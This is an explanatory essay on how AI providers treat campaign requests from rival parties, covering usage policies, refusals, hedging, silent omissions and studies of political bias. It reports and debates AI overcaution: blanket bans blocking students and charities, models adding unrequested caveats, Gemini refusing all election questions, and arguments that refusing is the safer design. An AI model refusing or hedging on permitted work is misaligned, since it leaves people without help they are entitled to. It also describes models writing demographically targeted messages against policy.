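# How AI models should treat campaign requests from competing political parties

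## What campaigns ask of AI models and how a model comes to refuse

Political campaigns use general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, to write speeches and adverts, choose audiences and research opponents. The companies that provide the models decide which of these jobs the models will do, and for whom. Suppose that in one week of a parliamentary election, eight parties each ask the same model for a 400-word leaflet on housing that gives the party's main pledges and a reason not to vote for its nearest rival. Six get what they asked for. The seventh gets its leaflet with an extra paragraph on economists' objections to rent caps. The eighth gets a polite refusal on the grounds that the model does not write political persuasion. No party can see what the others received, and the provider may not know either.

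Each of the eight made a campaign request, meaning a request for help in winning votes, money or support for or against a party, candidate or ballot measure. A request counts whether it comes from a volunteer with a free account or from party headquarters. Such requests are now routine, at least among American professionals. In *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), the American Association of Political Consultants' poll of 213 members, 57% said they used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier. The poll also found that 74% used ChatGPT, a large enough share that its maker's rules start to matter to elections.

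### Six kinds of request

Campaign requests come in six kinds, and they differ mainly in who hears the result and how many people it reaches.

The simplest request is to draft words for a human speaker. A candidate who needs a five-minute speech for a farmers' meeting, or answers to practise before a debate, will say the words aloud and have to stand by them. Mass messages, such as fundraising emails, texts, social media posts and adverts, reach voters without a speaker in between. A leaflet is a mild case, since the model writes it once and the campaign prints copies. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) gives an extreme example, Push Digital Group, a Republican firm that uses AI to produce hundreds of variants of an advert automatically.

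Targeting means using data about people or groups to choose which message each one gets. A campaign might send a leaflet about pensions to one street and a leaflet about housing to the next. Some campaigns also want chatbots that talk to voters directly. The start-up Delphi built one called Dean.Bot, which mimicked the congressman Dean Phillips, for a political group backing his run for president. Opposition research means collecting and checking information about a rival for use in a campaign, for example by searching ten years of parliamentary votes for ones that contradict this year's manifesto. Internal work is material for the campaign's own use, such as candidate briefings, polling summaries, budgets and rally schedules.

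Most of the demand is for work that voters never see. The newsletter Anchor Change surveyed 68 American campaign professionals in May 2026 and found that 65% used AI for research and 59% for drafting, but only 22% for voter targeting and 18% for chatbots or automated replies to voters. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, but the larger AAPC survey found a similar pattern. More consultants named internal drafting, summarising research and brainstorming among AI's most valuable uses than named emails, texts or fundraising appeals. Targeting and public chatbots, both of which OpenAI forbids in its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, are still minority uses.

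These kinds of request overlap. A speech becomes a mass message when an aide pastes it into an email to 200,000 supporters, and the model cannot detect this. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* groups emails, fundraising copy and speeches into one category. It reports that 71% of Republican and 50% of Democratic professionals use AI for this work, but the figures don't show how much of it a rule against mass messages would affect.

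When a voter asks a model whom to vote for, the worry is what advice the model itself gives, whereas in campaign work a party puts its name to the words and everyone knows whose side they are on. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.01% of the American ones asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day concerned elections or voting, and that most of those people wanted information.

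### Where a refusal can arise

When the eighth party's leaflet fails to appear, the cause may lie in any of five places.

The provider starts with a usage policy, its published rules on what people may use its models for. The policy binds users, much as terms of service do, but it doesn't block any requests by itself, so the provider's staff then have to make the models follow it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes in unusual detail how one company does this.

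Anthropic's policy staff discuss with the teams that fine-tune Claude what it should and should not do. When they find a problem, they can change the reward models, which score responses during training. Anthropic also uses training to encourage political neutrality. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewards the model for responses that reflect chosen values and traits, including treating different political viewpoints in equal depth. Training produces a tendency spread across the model's numerical weights, not a list of forbidden topics that someone could look up.

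Whether a model refuses can also depend on the system prompt, the provider's standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. On Claude.ai, the system prompt includes explicit instructions on political neutrality in every conversation. A firm that builds a campaign tool on the developer interface writes its own system prompt, so a party using that tool may get a leaflet from the same model that refused a rival party in the consumer app.

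Automatic filters run alongside the conversation. Anthropic's filters, which it calls classifiers, are versions of Claude that it has adapted to spot particular violations. If a classifier flags a request, the system can immediately add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply. Steering matters for campaigns because the party might get a more cautious leaflet, which need not look like a refusal.

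As a last resort, an AI company can act against the account. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, the company may warn a user or throttle, limit, suspend or end access on suspicion of a violation. The previous version referred to violations the company had learned of, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. In January 2024, OpenAI cut off Delphi's access over Dean.Bot. The group behind the bot reportedly planned to try again with an open-source alternative (The Verge Today, *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*). Losing an account mid-campaign is far worse for a party than having one leaflet refused, because the party also loses the model's help with briefings and budget spreadsheets.

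The wording of a refusal gives outsiders a rough clue to its source. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models, most of them from 2024, to describe 2,371 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. They attribute error messages and canned texts that recur word for word to filters, and refusals that the model composes afresh to training. With its adjustable filters off, Google's Gemini refused 0.1% of the English requests; at the default setting it refused 4.6%, nearly all as error messages. The two runs used different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not account for the whole gap, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully distinguish filtering from a model's ignorance of the person.

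### Why the rule and the behaviour differ

Different teams build these layers at different times, and the results do not always agree.

A company's usage rules can change faster than its models. In 2024 Anthropic prohibited all campaigning and lobbying with Claude (*U.S. elections readiness*, 2024). It lifted that ban in September 2025, after users complained that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing (*Usage policy update*, 2025). In November 2026 it also dropped a remaining ban on personalised campaign targeting. A model that learned to decline campaign work under the old rules will keep declining it until someone trains or instructs it otherwise.

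The written rule can also be stricter than the practice. OpenAI's rules once listed fundraising emails among the forbidden uses. Then Kim Malfacini, who had helped write the rules, told The New York Times that campaigns could use the tools and that the company objected only to "the scaled use". A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, describes the confusion this caused and notes that OpenAI revised the wording after the newspaper contacted it. Until then, a party that obeyed the written rule went without help that a less scrupulous rival could have used.

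Filters make mistakes, and Anthropic now tells users that being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation". A model also can't apply some rules by looking only at the request in front of it. For example, whether an email counts as scaled messaging (campaign material produced or adapted in bulk for distribution to voters) depends on what happens after the model writes it. To catch scaled messaging, a provider has to monitor whole accounts over time, and Anthropic does look for misuse that is visible only in aggregate.

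Chance also affects whether a model refuses. Models write by sampling among likely words, so the same request can produce a leaflet one time and a refusal the next. The refusal the eighth party received is therefore weak evidence of bias until someone has sent all eight requests many times.

By Anthropic's own measure, the overall mismatch is very small. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a test of 600 election prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate, with requests for campaign content among the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. This is good evidence that these models no longer habitually refuse campaign work. But a single average over 600 prompts cannot show whether the rare failures affect the same party each time. It also counts each response as either appropriate or not, although much of what goes wrong with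 a leaflet falls somewhere in between.

### Refusals that do not look like refusals

A model refuses when it declines all or part of a task. In a full refusal, the party gets no leaflet. In a partial refusal, the model writes the section on building new homes but leaves out the one on asylum seekers in social housing, and says so. A model hedges when it does the whole task but adds caveats or opposing arguments that nobody requested, as the seventh party found. In a silent omission, the model leaves out the asylum section without saying so.

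Noels and colleagues mainly distinguish between what they call hard and soft censorship. Hard censorship is an explicit refusal, or an off-topic or placeholder reply. Soft censorship is an answer that leaves out or plays down notable elements. They measured soft censorship by counting an omission whenever a model left out something that at least 80% of the models mentioned, such as an accusation that a politician committed a war crime. The two kinds of censorship rarely occurred together. Wenxiaoyan, from the Chinese company Baidu, refused none of the requests about people born in China, but its English answers left out an accusation that met the 80% threshold for three of the nine Chinese-born figures who had one. The sample is small and Wenxiaoyan generally gives short answers, so this example illustrates the distinction but is weak evidence about Baidu.

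Researchers define the loaded word "censorship" differently. Noels and colleagues use it without implying intent. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses it only for refusals caused by a topic's political sensitivity rather than by safety rules, and excludes soft censorship because it does not map onto refusals. The motive hardly matters to a campaign, which doesn't get its leaflet either way. Hedging fits neither category because it adds material instead of removing it.

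The consensus test doesn't work for campaign writing because there is no agreed list of what a leaflet should contain. The request itself provides a better test, since it names the party's pledges and anyone can check whether the leaflet includes them all, though someone at headquarters has to do the checking. If a model refuses outright, the party knows at once and can go elsewhere, and if it hedges, the party can delete the hedging paragraph. But if it silently leaves out a pledge, the party may well print the leaflet without noticing.

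### What more than two parties add

An obvious way to check for this in a two-party contest is to send the same request for each side and compare the results. Anthropic tests for political bias in roughly this way, using prompts that express opposing viewpoints. The check is harder with eight parties, because they make 28 pairs and many of those aren't really opposites. A green party and a farmers' party, for example, disagree about nitrogen but may agree about pensions.

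A model may serve new and small parties poorly even if it has no bias against them, because its training data stops at a certain date. Anthropic warns that without web search, Claude will not know of recent developments such as candidate announcements. Germany's BSW was founded in January 2024 and thirteen months later fell just short of the 5% of votes it needed to enter the Bundestag. A model with older training data could have written a fluent leaflet for the Social Democrats and only a vague one for BSW, without refusing either party.

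Coalitions make it harder to tell which parties are opponents. Parties that attack each other in the spring may govern together by autumn, and two of them may want a joint leaflet while a third wants one against both. Parties may also refuse to work with a rival at all, as when the other parties in the Bundestag declined to govern with the AfD, which had come second in the 2025 German election. A provider has to decide whether every party on the ballot should get the same help. It also has to train a model to distinguish a hard-line pledge on migration, which is lawful campaigning, from the hateful content that its policy forbids, and mistakes in doing so will tend to affect the same party each time.

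Noels and colleagues found that several models refused far more often in one language than in another. Belgium has three official languages, and most of its parties campaign in only one of them, so a model could treat two Belgian parties differently purely because of the language they use.

Providers can respond to campaign requests in three ways. They can refuse all campaign work, as Anthropic's rules required in 2024, which treats the eight parties equally because none of them gets help. They can help every party with speeches, research and office work but refuse messaging at scale, including mass production, targeting and automated contact with voters, as OpenAI has chosen to do. Or they can help every party on the same terms and forbid only what would be wrong for any of them, such as deception. Anthropic has since moved towards this approach, which requires the provider to make sure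 that all eight parties get equally good leaflets.

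## The case for refusing all campaign work

Suppose the provider in the eight-party election had made its model decline every campaign request. All eight parties would have received the same two-line reply when they asked for a housing leaflet, and none could have complained about an extra paragraph on rent caps.

People who favour this rule argue that it treats all parties the same. A provider that helps parties may help some of them better than others without knowing it, which can't happen if it helps none of them. This argument doesn't depend on leaflets being harmful.

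The rule also spares the provider from deciding which pledges are too hateful to write or which parties on the ballot deserve help. The company can explain the rule in one sentence. A party that suspects favoritism only has to find out whether the model wrote a leaflet for any rival, rather than compare eight leaflets and argue about which is the most persuasive. A model can also apply the rule to a single request, whereas a rule against producing campaign messages at scale requires the provider to monitor whole accounts.

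AI companies have political interests too, since the winners of elections write the laws on AI. In May 2024 OpenAI (2024) endorsed a US Senate bill against deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates in political advertising. There was nothing improper in that, but if one of the eight parties promised strict controls on AI companies and then got a dull leaflet from ChatGPT, it would suspect that OpenAI's interests were the reason, and OpenAI would struggle to prove otherwise. A company avoids this suspicion if its model refuses campaign work from every party.

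Even-handed help may not protect a company either. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) describes a politically neutral donation that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan made in 2020 to support election infrastructure. Donald Trump later threatened Zuckerberg with jail over it.

### The rules that banned campaigning

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote bans on campaign work, but the reason they published was caution, not equal treatment.

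In March 2023, OpenAI forbade people to use its models to build products for political campaigning or lobbying. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* describes an early case in which OpenAI objected to how FiscalNote, a Washington company, was advertising ChatGPT for political work. OpenAI also said it was building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of campaign text.

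OpenAI's 2023 rule covered only some campaign work. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, it made an exception for "grassroots advocacy campaigns" and mostly listed high-volume material, demographic targeting and campaign chatbots. By early 2024, OpenAI's *Usage policies* were broader and ruled out "engaging in political campaigning or lobbying" altogether. OpenAI still prohibits "political campaigning" but now defines the term as scaled messaging, so the rule is no longer a blanket ban.

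Anthropic, by contrast, tightened its rules at first. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) forbade only businesses to use its models for political campaigning, advocacy and lobbying. A consultancy that wrote a party's adverts with Claude broke the rule, but a volunteer who drafted a leaflet at home arguably did not. The version in force from June 2024 applied to every user and forbade them to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". It also banned asking for votes, money or public support for a political entity. This was the most complete ban that either company wrote, and it lasted until September 2025.

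The companies' reasons for banning campaign work were provisional. In January 2024 OpenAI said it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion and would not allow campaign applications "until we know more". A month later, Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) justified a "cautious approach" on the grounds that generative AI was new. A company that bans campaign work for these reasons has to reconsider once it knows more. The uniformity argument is not provisional, because it would hold even if AI-written leaflets persuaded nobody. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, still prohibited campaign use in June 2026, according to Bernard.

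A ban treats parties uniformly only if the provider enforces it, and OpenAI at first enforced its ban poorly. In 2023 a Washington Post investigation, reported by Engadget, found that ChatGPT would readily break OpenAI's campaign rules. The Mozilla Foundation tried again in 2024 with an ordinary paid account and got personalised campaign adverts within about five minutes. Defenders can fairly answer that weak enforcement is the company's failing, not the rule's. A narrower ban on scaled messaging alone would also forbid personalised adverts, so it would have failed the same test.

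Anthropic's enforcement was more elaborate. The company altered prompts on Claude.ai, audited customers on its developer interface, and worked with Amazon and Google to catch misuse by people using Claude through their cloud services.

### What Gemini and Copilot decline

Google and Microsoft restricted their models around elections as well, but mainly in what they tell voters.

Google's *How we're approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* announced in December 2023 that Bard, as Gemini was then called, would answer only some types of election question, "out of an abundance of caution". During 2024 Google extended the limits to AI summaries in search, customised versions of Gemini and image generation, saying that users depend on it for reliable and up-to-date information. Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024) reported that when someone asked whom to vote for in the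 presidential election, Gemini was supposed to avoid the question entirely and send them to Google Search.

Google has since lifted much of this restriction. Bernard notes that by June 2026 Gemini was answering election queries again, although Google's default search page still left out AI content. In September, Richardson (2026) announced in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that the Gemini app would help people find polling places, registration deadlines and live results, and promised further limits on misleading election images. Google's *We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world* says the company wants its AI tools to offer a range of perspectives when a user asks for an opinion.

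Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids deceptive impersonation and deceptive claims about democratic processes, but not campaigning. Its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list six kinds of output to avoid, including threats to child safety and sexually explicit material, but not politics. In *Our approach to the Gemini app*, Google gives the example of a request for a letter about how lower taxes can better support communities, and says Gemini should fulfil it. A letter for a cause differs from a leaflet for a party, but Google also trains campaigns in using AI, so it seems to allow both.

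Microsoft's position is similar, though less clear. Microsoft's (2025) Copilot terms, published in October, forbid disinformation and using Copilot to infer people's political opinions. They also limit Copilot to personal use, so a party headquarters would need one of the business products. The code of conduct for those products doesn't ban campaigning either, but Microsoft forbids customers to simulate a politician's voice or image, even with the politician's consent, so a candidate can't clone her own voice for a phone message. Microsoft's *Navigating campaigns in the era of AI* offers campaigns free training and commits the company to ensuring that they "have the tools to succeed", which suggests that Microsoft is willing to serve them.

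Copilot has been cautious with voters. Windows Central reported that it declined a basic question about upcoming elections that ChatGPT answered in detail. Microsoft still applies some of that caution in its search products. Its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), a report to the EU on Bing in the second half of 2025, lists restrictions on AI answers about "certain types of election-related content". It also mentions blocklists and classifiers that limit images and some other content about politicians. Such filters could block a candidate's leaflet as well as a voter's question, even though no rule forbids the leaflet.

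### A top mark for silence

Gemini got the best rating in a test before Germany's federal election of February 2025 because at the time it declined to answer election questions. Weinmann and Allen ran the test, reported in *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, for Democracy Reporting International, which has checked chatbots' election answers since 2024. They put 22 questions to six chatbots in German and English on 21 and 22 January. Fifteen questions were about procedure, such as how to vote by post. The other seven were political, and in six of those a voter named a worry, such as immigration or the economy, and asked which party to vote for.

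In the study, a political answer counted as unbiased if it covered the positions of most of the seven main parties. Different answers could leave out different parties, since not every party has a strong position on every topic.

| Chatbot | Political answers rated biased (of 14) | Procedural answers rated false or misleading (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Refused all | Refused all |
| Grok | 2 | 2 |
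| Copilot | 9 | Refused all |
| ChatGPT 4.0 Turbo | 10 | 2 |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 12 | 6 |
| Perplexity | 12 | 10 |

Four of the chatbots tended to leave out two parties on the left, Die Linke and the newly founded BSW. On climate change, five of twelve answers suggested voting for the Greens or the Social Democrats. Weinmann and Allen concluded that companies should either train their chatbots to give no information on elections or politics in any language, as Google had done, or follow the European Commission's guidelines in full. They reasoned that voters may act on a wrong answer but can look elsewhere if they get none.

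Their rating penalizes errors but not failures to answer, so a chatbot that was offline for those two days would have tied with Gemini. Gemini left out all seven parties, even though the test for bias was whether an answer left parties out.

For procedural questions, this is still a sensible way to score, because a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting and an official website has the right one. The reasoning is weaker for campaign requests, which the test did not include. Official websites don't write party leaflets, and a party knows its own pledges well enough to spot a mistake before printing. The results do give blanket refusal some support, though, because models that engaged with a multi-party election repeatedly shortchanged the same parties. The exact scores mean little with only seven political questions, but a provider that wants to help all parties has to show that the leaflets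 its model writes don't have the same fault.

By contrast, Bernard points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both count a refusal to discuss certain political topics against a model when they measure bias, though he doubts that such refusals are a sign of bias at all. Anthropic argued in April 2026 that models which answer election questions accurately and impartially can benefit democracy. The accuracy argument for silence also weakens as models improve. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google AI before the 2026 midterms, found that answers to common voter questions were still incomplete and inconsistent, but more accurate than before.

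### Citizens, charities and students

Anthropic's 2024 wording covered any "issue or position" and applied to everyone, including people who weren't working for a party. Read literally, it prohibited helping a tenant write a letter asking the council to cap rents, because that is lobbying. On the same reading, it prohibited helping a food bank draft an appeal for free school meals, or a student write an assigned essay in favour of votes at 16.

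One reply is that the ban is broad on purpose. If it covered only parties, a party could send its request through a friendly charity, or run an advert about "eight years of failed housing policy" that names nobody. A weaker reply is that the provider can enforce a broad rule gently. Anthropic said that it would warn users first and that staff would review any suspension, so the student was unlikely to lose her account. But a model that has learned the rule will decline her essay even if she keeps her account.

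Defenders of a ban have a stronger case if they limit it to candidates, parties and ballot measures. The uniformity argument applies to rivals in a contest, so it is no reason to refuse a tenant who isn't competing in one. The drawback is that a charity friendly to one side could still get help. OpenAI's exception for grassroots groups had the same weakness, because someone had to decide which groups were really grassroots. Anthropic later lifted its general ban instead of narrowing it to parties.

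### Deciding what counts as political

Even a narrow ban requires someone to define where campaigning begins, and Google and Anthropic have drawn that line differently. Google wants Gemini to write a letter supporting lower taxes when asked, but Anthropic's 2024 policy, read literally, prohibited that kind of request.

Campaign work is harder to identify when the request comes from a government. Suppose a housing minister wants a speech announcing 10,000 new homes, three weeks before polling day. The speech is government business, but it's also her party's best campaign material. The opposition's response to it is plainly campaigning. A provider that writes the first and refuses the second has helped the party in office while following its own rule. The 2024 policy, in a clause that didn't mention campaigns, also let Anthropic agree different restrictions with certain government customers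 to suit their public mission, if the company judged the safeguards adequate.

Defenders answer that every rule has a boundary, and that drawing this one fairly is far easier than judging whether eight leaflets are equally good. Staff can classify a document by its type without knowing which party sent it. They can publish the list of refused types before the campaign starts and add ministers' speeches to it for the final weeks, much as British civil servants hold back government announcements before an election.

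This answer is convincing for anything that names a party or candidate, but less convincing for texts about issues, because parties campaign on different issues. If a filter classifies migration as political and farm subsidies as ordinary policy, the anti-immigration party gets a refusal and the farmers' party gets its text, although both made the same kind of request. A provider with a blanket ban would therefore still have to check whether it treats parties evenly. In 2024, with its own ban in force, Anthropic was still testing Claude for "political parity" across candidates and topics.

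## The case for refusing only messaging at scale

A blanket ban on campaign requests blocks a student's essay and a volunteer's speech along with a million automated texts. A provider can avoid much of this overreach by refusing only messaging at scale, as OpenAI does, and helping with everything else, whichever party asks.

The case for refusing only messaging at scale is that AI makes such messaging newly practical. Campaigns could always hire someone to write a speech, and one more speech does voters little harm. But before AI, no campaign could afford to write a different letter to every household or hold thousands of conversations at once. Speeches are also public, so rivals and reporters can object to them. When a campaign sends different emails to fifty audiences, none of them knows what the others read. A provider that writes the speech but declines the emails still gives the campaign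 ordinary help, while sparing voters the mass tailored messages. How much this protects voters depends partly on how far such messages change votes.

This approach is harder to carry out than a blanket ban, because the provider has to write equally good speeches for all eight parties and decide when a message becomes "scaled".

### What OpenAI allows and forbids

OpenAI's usage policy defines political campaigning as generating or distributing scaled messages that advocate for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The messages can be text, audio or images. The advocacy can be implied, so leaving out the words "vote for" doesn't exempt a campaign from the rule. The rule applies to every user, including volunteers and charities.

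A campaign may use ChatGPT to brainstorm slogans and to draft speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver. It may also use ChatGPT for internal memos, event planning, summaries of polls and public records, coding, cybersecurity, and analysing data for budgets or policy.

OpenAI forbids using its models to create campaign emails, texts, robocalls, social media posts and personalised adverts, or automate sending them. It also forbids messages written for particular segments of voters "even if a human reviews them before they are sent", which suggests the company worries more about volume and tailoring than about mistakes an editor would catch. Campaigns may not use the models to decide which voter or donor should get which message, to run public chatbots, or to feed messages into outside distribution tools.

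OpenAI says these limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". This is a reasonable aim, since voters may need to learn that a personal-sounding text can come from a machine, and legislatures are slow. It's hard to know when they have had enough time, though. In 2024 the company said it was waiting until it knew more about personalised persuasion, which research could in principle settle, but it hasn't said what would show that society has adapted.

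The rule has stayed the same through the 2026 elections. On 20 October, two weeks before the US midterms, OpenAI updated *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) to repeat the ban and state that it includes images and video. The company also listed everyday writing and translation among the tasks that campaigns may give its models. OpenAI's usage policies that took effect on 20 November still prohibit campaigning and lobbying. The line on campaigning is unchanged from the November 2025 policy, and the revisions covered other matters, such as training rival models and protecting teenagers.

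One provision lets OpenAI grant particular partners exceptions to some of its restrictions, case by case. Its example is national security work, but the wording is loose enough to cover a campaign firm. If OpenAI ever exempted a firm that worked for one of the eight parties, the other seven would have good reason to complain of unequal treatment.

### The ban on political adverts

OpenAI also refuses to sell political advertising in ChatGPT. Its *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, ban adverts that support or oppose a candidate, party or referendum, encourage or discourage voting, or address taxes, climate policy and other contested public issues. OpenAI doesn't place other companies' adverts beside conversations about campaigning either.

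Government bodies can't advertise in ChatGPT, even with public service announcements. This partly solves the problem of the housing minister who announces new homes three weeks before polling day. She may get help with her speech, but her department can't buy ads to publicise the homes.

The ban matters more now that adverts can be interactive. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user click an advert and start a conversation with a business's own AI agent. Without the ban, a party could pay to put a persuasive chatbot in front of people who had come to ChatGPT for something else.

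OpenAI can enforce the advertising ban more easily than the messaging rule because it controls where the adverts appear. It reviews each advert and the page it links to before the advert runs, mostly with automated systems. A campaign email leaves ChatGPT as ordinary text, and OpenAI has no similar chance to review it before it is sent. The company has promised the advertising ban only for "this cycle", so parties may be able to buy adverts in later elections.

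### One request in four versions

Suppose the farmers' party makes four requests based on its housing pledges. It first asks for a five-minute stump speech, then for one fundraising email. Next it asks for fifty versions of the email, ten for each of five age groups, and finally for a chatbot to answer voters' questions on its website.

The usage policy covers what the party may do, and the Model Spec, a public document, covers how OpenAI's models should behave (OpenAI, 2025). Under the October 2025 version, the model may write persuasive political text for a broad audience, but not text designed to manipulate the views of a particular person or demographic group. Neither users nor developers can override this restriction. In OpenAI's examples, the model writes a speech on why "Candidate X" is the best choice, but declines to write posts that play on the economic worries of British 18-to-25-year-olds.

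| Request | What the party may do | What the model may do |
|---|---|---|
| Stump speech | Allowed | Allowed |
| One fundraising email | Unclear | Allowed for a broad audience |
| Fifty versions by age group | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Chatbot for voters | Forbidden | May give general arguments, but not tailor them to the voter |

The speech is the easy case, but allowing messages because a person delivers them produces some odd results. A party could get a phone script for 300 volunteers to read to voters, but not the same words for a robocall.

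It is unclear whether OpenAI's rule forbids drafting a single campaign email. The definition covers only scaled messaging, and one draft doesn't sound like scale. But the list of forbidden uses includes "campaign emails" without giving a number, and campaigns usually send an email to many people. OpenAI suggests that campaigns ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts scaled content or automates its distribution. By that test, a volunteer who emails ten friends probably complies with the rule and a headquarters that emails 200,000 supporters does not, even if the two emails are identical.

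Translation raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI permits it, but a party that has its leaflet translated into Turkish is also adapting a message for one group of voters. The sensible reading is that OpenAI allows a faithful translation but not a Turkish version with different pledges. OpenAI could settle this by adding another example.

Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, finds the line arbitrary. He complained to The Washington Post that ChatGPT may help a campaign work out a policy on educating young children but may not write the social media post that promotes it. A defender can answer that the post goes to voters and the policy paper doesn't. This answer works well for a thousand automated posts, but it's much weaker for one post that a candidate will read, edit and publish under her own name, which is closer to a short speech than to mass production.

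The fifty email versions and the chatbot are clear cases for refusal, even if staff check the emails and the chatbot is accurate. Some campaigns already want both tailoring and conversation in one product. OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) describes bots that imitate candidates in text messages and talk to thousands of potential voters at once. The bots also record what each voter wants for the campaign to use in later messages. Aaron Sheeks, whose company Akillion lets clients run their own language models, said many of his clients were running for office.

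### What one conversation shows

The model can recognise a request for targeted messaging more easily than a request for messaging at scale. A staff member who asks for an email aimed at pensioners has stated the audience, but she need not mention how many people will receive it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a model rarely knows what will happen to its output.

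She can also get the fifty versions one at a time. On Monday she asks for a fundraising email about housing. On Tuesday, in a new conversation, she asks for a shorter one that mentions pensions, and on Wednesday for one about student rents. If she never names an age group, each request looks like a request for a single email, which the model is allowed to write.

This probably explains why OpenAI gives the model a rule about audiences and leaves the rule about volume mostly to users and to its own monitoring. The division is practical, but ChatGPT may write an email that the party isn't allowed to send, so a campaign can't treat the model's help as permission.

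The model also has to guard against people who lie about who a message is for. In another of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old man with daughters is leaning towards Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him relevant information and the general case for the other candidate, without building an argument around his age and his daughters. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get a targeted message by pretending to be its target. The precaution makes sense, but a voter who really does want his views tested gets a less useful answer.

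### What The Washington Post found

The Washington Post investigated how campaigns were using ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes the investigation at length. The newspaper found 39 congressional candidates whose campaign finance filings reported payments for an OpenAI subscription.

Paying for ChatGPT doesn't break any rule, since campaigns may use it for speeches and office work. Only two of the 39 said in their filings that they had used the subscription for advertising, which OpenAI forbids. The true number is probably higher. Consultants told the Post that the filings understate how many candidates use AI to write to voters. Wilson said that most people were using it for emails, adverts and scripts but nobody would announce it.

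In late July and early August, Post reporters also asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and it wrote several. When they sent the same prompt about a month later, it declined and offered general fundraising language. The first response was a failure because both the usage policy and the Model Spec prohibit messages for a demographic group. The later refusal was correct. OpenAI may have fixed something in between, but two attempts a month apart aren't enough to show that.

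The other test concerned an email asking for donations to a named candidate. ChatGPT wrote it, then refused an identical prompt later the same day. It's harder to say which response was the mistake here, because the Model Spec allows general political persuasion but OpenAI's list of forbidden uses includes campaign emails. Better training won't make the model consistent on this request until OpenAI decides which answer it wants.

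This kind of inconsistency can treat parties unequally even when the model has no preference among them. Suppose ChatGPT refuses such an email one time in ten, at random, and each of the eight parties asks once. The chance that at least one party is refused is about 57% (1 − 0.9^8). But a party that asks again after a refusal has a 99% chance of getting its email within two attempts. Random refusals therefore favour campaigns whose staff know to try again.

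The Post's 2023 investigation, which Engadget reported, is poor evidence about ChatGPT today because OpenAI has since replaced the models and reworded the rule.

Broader tests also find that OpenAI's models don't always follow the company's instructions. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own test of 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec, GPT-4o complied on 72% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't weight the prompts by importance or by how often people make such requests. The prompts also cover 225 points, with an average of fewer than three prompts each, which is too few to judge how a model handles campaign work.

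*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, tested 16 models from six companies against their developers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the company's rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better at presenting varied political opinions. GPT-4.1 is now old, but the contrast is plausible because a model can more easily learn to give balanced answers than to recognize whom a message is really for.

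### Watching accounts instead of conversations

Defenders of the rule reply that the model doesn't have to catch everything. A provider can look at a whole account, where mass production is much easier to see. An account that asks for forty fundraising emails in a week, uploads a donor list and connects to a mailing service looks different from one that asks for a speech.

OpenAI has relied on this kind of enforcement since April 2025, when it dropped persuasion from its pre-release safety testing and began handling it through its terms of service and monitoring. Fortune (2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, calling the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought the change was reasonable, partly because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release. That is a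 fair point about campaigns, because a test before release can measure how persuasive an email is but not how many people a party will send it to.

Investigators can find things that aren't visible in a single conversation. In October 2026, OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts that had tried to influence politics in Latin America, especially in Argentina and Bolivia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them creating campaign content with its models. Many of their requests would have looked like office work if viewed one at a time.

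OpenAI has also banned accounts that generated posts, comments and cartoons for covert political campaigns on American tariffs and data centres, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). Shortly before the midterms, the company set up an election "war room" to watch for uses that broke its terms, Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races*.

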